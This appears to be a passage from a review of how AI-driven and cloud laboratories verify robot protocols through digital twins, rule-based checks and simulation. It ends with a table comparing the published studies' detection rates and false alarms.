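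Simulation can make independent checks more thorough. Google's VERID framework keeps a digital copy of a laboratory bench and updates it as the robot works. The copy records the position of the robot's arm, the volume in each well, the reagents and the remaining pipette tips, according to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026). Before a command reaches the robot, the software confirms that the tip won't hit anything or draw up air from an empty well, and that the container is the right kind. It also keeps video and a log of every action so researchers can trace problems later.

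The running record of volumes should let VERID reject a transfer that is possible on its own but not after the earlier ones, as a step-by-step simulation in LabOP does. The tests for collisions, empty wells and wrong containers all check whether a protocol can be carried out. The copy also records which reagents are on the bench, so Google could presumably add a rule about dangerous mixtures, but the report mentions none.

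Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presents the project as a way to design molecules in fast cycles of prediction and experiment. Its main result, a set of proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets, is evidence that the whole system can do useful work. It doesn't show how many bad commands VERID stopped, and 张 gives no count either. The news report describes one error that reached the results. While screening for molecules that bind myoglobin, a muscle protein, the system identified what looked like a better one, but an experiment with controls showed that the molecule wasn't really recognising its target, though the commands had presumably been fine. Google's researchers still review the sequences and plans and supervise the robot, and the company calls the system a research prototype.

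AutoDNA, the automated laboratory in Shanghai, also relies on simulation, but it is unclear how many errors the simulation catches or how much more often runs would fail without it. A fair comparison would be to run the same generated programs with and without simulation and count the failures.

The errors a simulation can catch depend on what it models. *AEGIS* discusses a digital copy of another laboratory that models the movement of the robots and the transfer of plates between them, but not the liquid inside the pipette. It could reveal a collision, but not an empty tip or an air bubble. Bubbles are hard to detect even during a run. In the *AEGIS* team's recorded trials, the camera system caught one in six bubbles.

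*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version of the same idea. A scientist or agent describes the experiment it wants, and software checks the description against the state of the laboratory before turning it into commands, then checks again while the experiment runs. The second check matters in a cloud laboratory, where samples may run low or an instrument may drift out of calibration while a protocol waits in a queue.

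Yang and colleagues also explain why the description needs a common vocabulary. Some centrifuges take their speed in revolutions per minute and others as a multiple of gravity, and the conversion depends on the size of the rotor:

force = 0.00001118 × radius in cm × (revolutions per minute)²

A centrifuge with a 10-centimetre rotor produces about 1,000 times gravity at 3,000 revolutions per minute. If an agent means 3,000 times gravity but enters 3,000 on a machine set in revolutions per minute, the samples get a third of the intended force. A check has to include the unit to catch this error, because 3,000 is within range in both units.

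In a case study at a University of Michigan battery laboratory, the researchers used the proposal to run a real experiment on how well a solution conducts ions. Like the AutoDNA and VERID experiments, this one shows that the checks let good requests through. The researchers would have to submit bad requests to measure how many errors the checks catch.

### What carries over to a cloud laboratory

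Neither these studies nor the campaigns at Strateos and Ginkgo measured how many errors a commercial cloud laboratory's own checks catch, and the providers' published documentation does not report it. A provider may well have tested its software privately, since it would be odd to maintain hundreds of rules without trying them on bad requests.

The published rates shouldn't be applied directly to Emerald or Ginkgo. Big Kahuna and the OT-2 are each a single type of robot, while Emerald has more than 200 instrument models and a language that fills in many details for the user. Emerald's checks would have fewer pipetting errors to catch and more conflicts between settings. The general findings are more likely to apply, namely that written rules greatly reduced false alarms for most of the models and that a simulator passed protocols that were executable but wrong.

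The biggest gap is in chemistry, where no test with published figures has given a checker a set of dangerous reactions and counted how many it stopped. *AEGIS* mentions a partial precedent, a programming language called BioScript that checks for unsafe mixtures on microfluidic chips, which move tiny amounts of liquid through narrow channels. For testers to be about 95% confident that a bench-scale check misses fewer than 1% of a given type of hazard, it would have to catch every one of about 300 examples (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Emerald's validators return an answer without creating a protocol, so a test of that size wouldn't need any reagents.

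The table covers the tests that come with figures.

| Study | Checker | Types of error | Cases | Result | Question tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panapitiya and colleagues, self-checks | Language model reviewing a protocol from its own system | Wrong amounts, missing or extra steps | 5 experiments, 20 versions, 10 runs each | Errors in amounts fell by 37% to more than 50% with unguided checks; no detection rate | Partly form and executability; mainly agreement with an expert's protocol |
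| Panapitiya and colleagues, simulation | The robot's own software | Instructions the robot can't carry out | 5 expert-guided protocols | Accepted all 5, apparently including at least 2 with known faults | Executability |
| *AEGIS*, with rules | Five language models, each with 22 written rules | Shared tips, wrong order, missing ingredients | 13 planted errors, 9 correct protocols | All 13 caught; 1 to 3 false alarms | None of the four; experimental design |
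| *AEGIS*, without rules | The same five models | The same | The same | All 13 caught; 3 to 8 false alarms | None of the four; experimental design |
| *AEGIS*, rules only | Pattern-matching program | The same | 15 faulty protocols, counting the 2 tutorials, and 9 correct | 10 caught; 2 false alarms | None of the four; experimental design |
| *PhysDox* | Language models | Physically unworkable sensing protocols | 4 model variants | 20.85% of valid protocols flagged on average, 14.44% with tools | Roughly executability, outside chemistry |
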